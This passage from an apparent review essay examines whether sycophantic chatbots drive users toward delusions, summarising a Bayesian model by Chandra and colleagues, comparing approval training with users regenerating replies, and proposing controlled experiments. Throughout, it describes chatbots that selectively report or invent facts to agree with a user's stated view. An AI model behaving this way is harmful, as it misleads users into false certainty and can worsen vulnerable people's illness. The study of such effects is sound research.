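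Experiments could measure effects closer to delusions without trying to cause them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking people after a short chat how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and recording how they sleep that night. Its reason is that two users can write almost the same words in very different mental states, so analyzing text cannot replace examining the person.

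### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, uses a mathematical model of a user instead of human participants. The user reasons perfectly from the evidence she thinks she has. She considers one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts by giving each answer a 50% probability, and in this example the correct answer is that vaccines are safe.

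Each round has four steps.

1. The user states one of the two opinions. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
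4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

In the last step, the user applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that vaccines are dangerous by the reply's likelihood ratio. A reply that points to danger multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and a reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. If she begins by voicing a doubt and the chatbot supports it, her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice the doubt again, and a second supportive reply raises her belief to 69%. It passes 99% once she has received twelve more replies pointing to danger than to safety. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

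With an impartial chatbot, this would happen in fewer than 1% of conversations. If every reply were sycophantic, it would happen in half of them, because the user would become certain of whichever opinion she happened to favour early on. Even if only one reply in ten were sycophantic, the rate would be significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. If each fact has a 40% chance of pointing to danger, at least one of two will do so 64% of the time. A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated from its replies how often it was, spiralled much less. She was still at some risk from a moderately sycophantic chatbot, whose bias was harder to detect than constant agreement.

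The results show that selective agreement can mislead a user who is neither foolish nor ill, but they don't show how often it would mislead real users. Chandra and colleagues, citing SycEval, put the sycophancy of current chatbots at 50% to 70%, which is far above the rate at which models in that test gave up a *correct* answer.

The user in the model has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, never loses sleep and can't become manic. Her "delusion" is 99% confidence in a false claim, and she would give it up if enough replies gave evidence against it. The model is therefore a better description of how someone might be misinformed, as Allan Brooks perhaps was, than of a psychotic illness.

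The model also leaves all selection of evidence to the chatbot. Suppose instead that the chatbot is impartial, but the user regenerates each reply, with new facts each time, until one supports her, and then forgets the ones she rejected. The replies she counts would be the same as those from a chatbot that always flatters her, and half of her conversations would end in the same false certainty. A perfect reasoner would remember the rejected replies and allow for them, but many real users probably wouldn't. The mathematics shows what one-sided replies can do, whether the company's training or the user's choices made them one-sided.

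### Approval training or user steering

According to Claim 5, approval training is to blame rather than user steering. The part about approval training has reasonable support. In its account of its April 2025 update, OpenAI places part of the blame on a signal based on users' ratings. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a test called SYCON, in which models trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic. *Lost in Delusion* cites work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to sound warmer made them more likely to validate false beliefs. Neither kind of training is the same as rewarding approval, but both results show that a developer can make a model more agreeable by training it further. In Cheng's experiments, agreeable replies influenced people.

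The 2025 reports give almost no support for blaming approval training, which is training on people's ratings, rather than some other cause. Nearly everyone in them used a model trained this way, so the reports can't show what would have happened with one that wasn't. The comparison would be a base model, which has only learned to predict text. A base model has no particular tendency to please, but the user's own messages can still lead it to agree.

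Choosing among replies could then make up for the missing approval training. Suppose a base model endorses a delusion in 20% of its replies and the approval-trained version does so in 60%. If a user sees five replies to each message, the chance that at least one endorses his delusion is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with the base model and 99% with the trained one. If he keeps an endorsing reply whenever there is one, he will get slightly more endorsements from the base model than a user who sees only one reply to each message gets from the trained model.

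Those percentages are invented. Nobody knows how often the people in the 2025 reports rejected a reply, partly because readable transcripts tend to leave out the rejected ones. Most users probably accept the first reply nearly every time. If so, approval training would matter more than regeneration, though users could still steer the chatbot through what they wrote. Both probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

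### The missing experiment

To measure the effects of approval training and of choosing among replies, researchers would need the same model before and after the training. A raw base model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so they would first have to teach it to hold a conversation, using written examples that neither flatter nor agree too readily. They would then keep one copy as it is and give a second copy the approval training. Half the participants would use each copy. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people either to see one reply at a time or to pick from five.

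| Group | Rise in certainty if approval training does the harm | Rise in certainty if choosing among replies does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval training, one reply | Small | Small |
| Before approval training, choice of five | Small | Large |
| After approval training, one reply | Large | Small |
| After approval training, choice of five | Large | Large |

Researchers could run a first version without participants by sending scripted delusional messages to both copies, generating five replies to each message, and comparing a randomly chosen reply with the most agreeable one. Distinguishing a 20% endorsement rate from a 30% rate would take about 290 replies per group, and more if the replies came from the same few conversations. Outsiders could start with models from developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, that publish versions from before and after preference training.

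An experiment with people would have to use a harmless false belief, such as that a list of random numbers contains a hidden message. The researchers would exclude anyone with a personal or family history of psychosis or mania, limit the hours spent chatting, and tell everyone the truth at the end. They would measure each person's certainty before and after the chats, and then show how a computer had produced the numbers. Someone who still insisted that the numbers contained a message would be showing a little of the resistance to evidence that separates a delusion from a mistake.

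That would still be an experiment on beliefs, not on psychosis. An ethical trial in people who are already ill has to aim to reduce their risk. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised comparisons of chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. Researchers could randomly assign patients who already use a chatbot for hours a day to keep their usual model or switch to a less agreeable one, and psychiatrists who did not know the assignments could track their symptoms. If the patients who switched did better, that would support claim 2, that chatbots have worsened particular people's illness, and the part of claim 5 about training. The researchers would also need to save every rejected reply, because patients who dislike the less agreeable model may regenerate its answers until it agrees with them.
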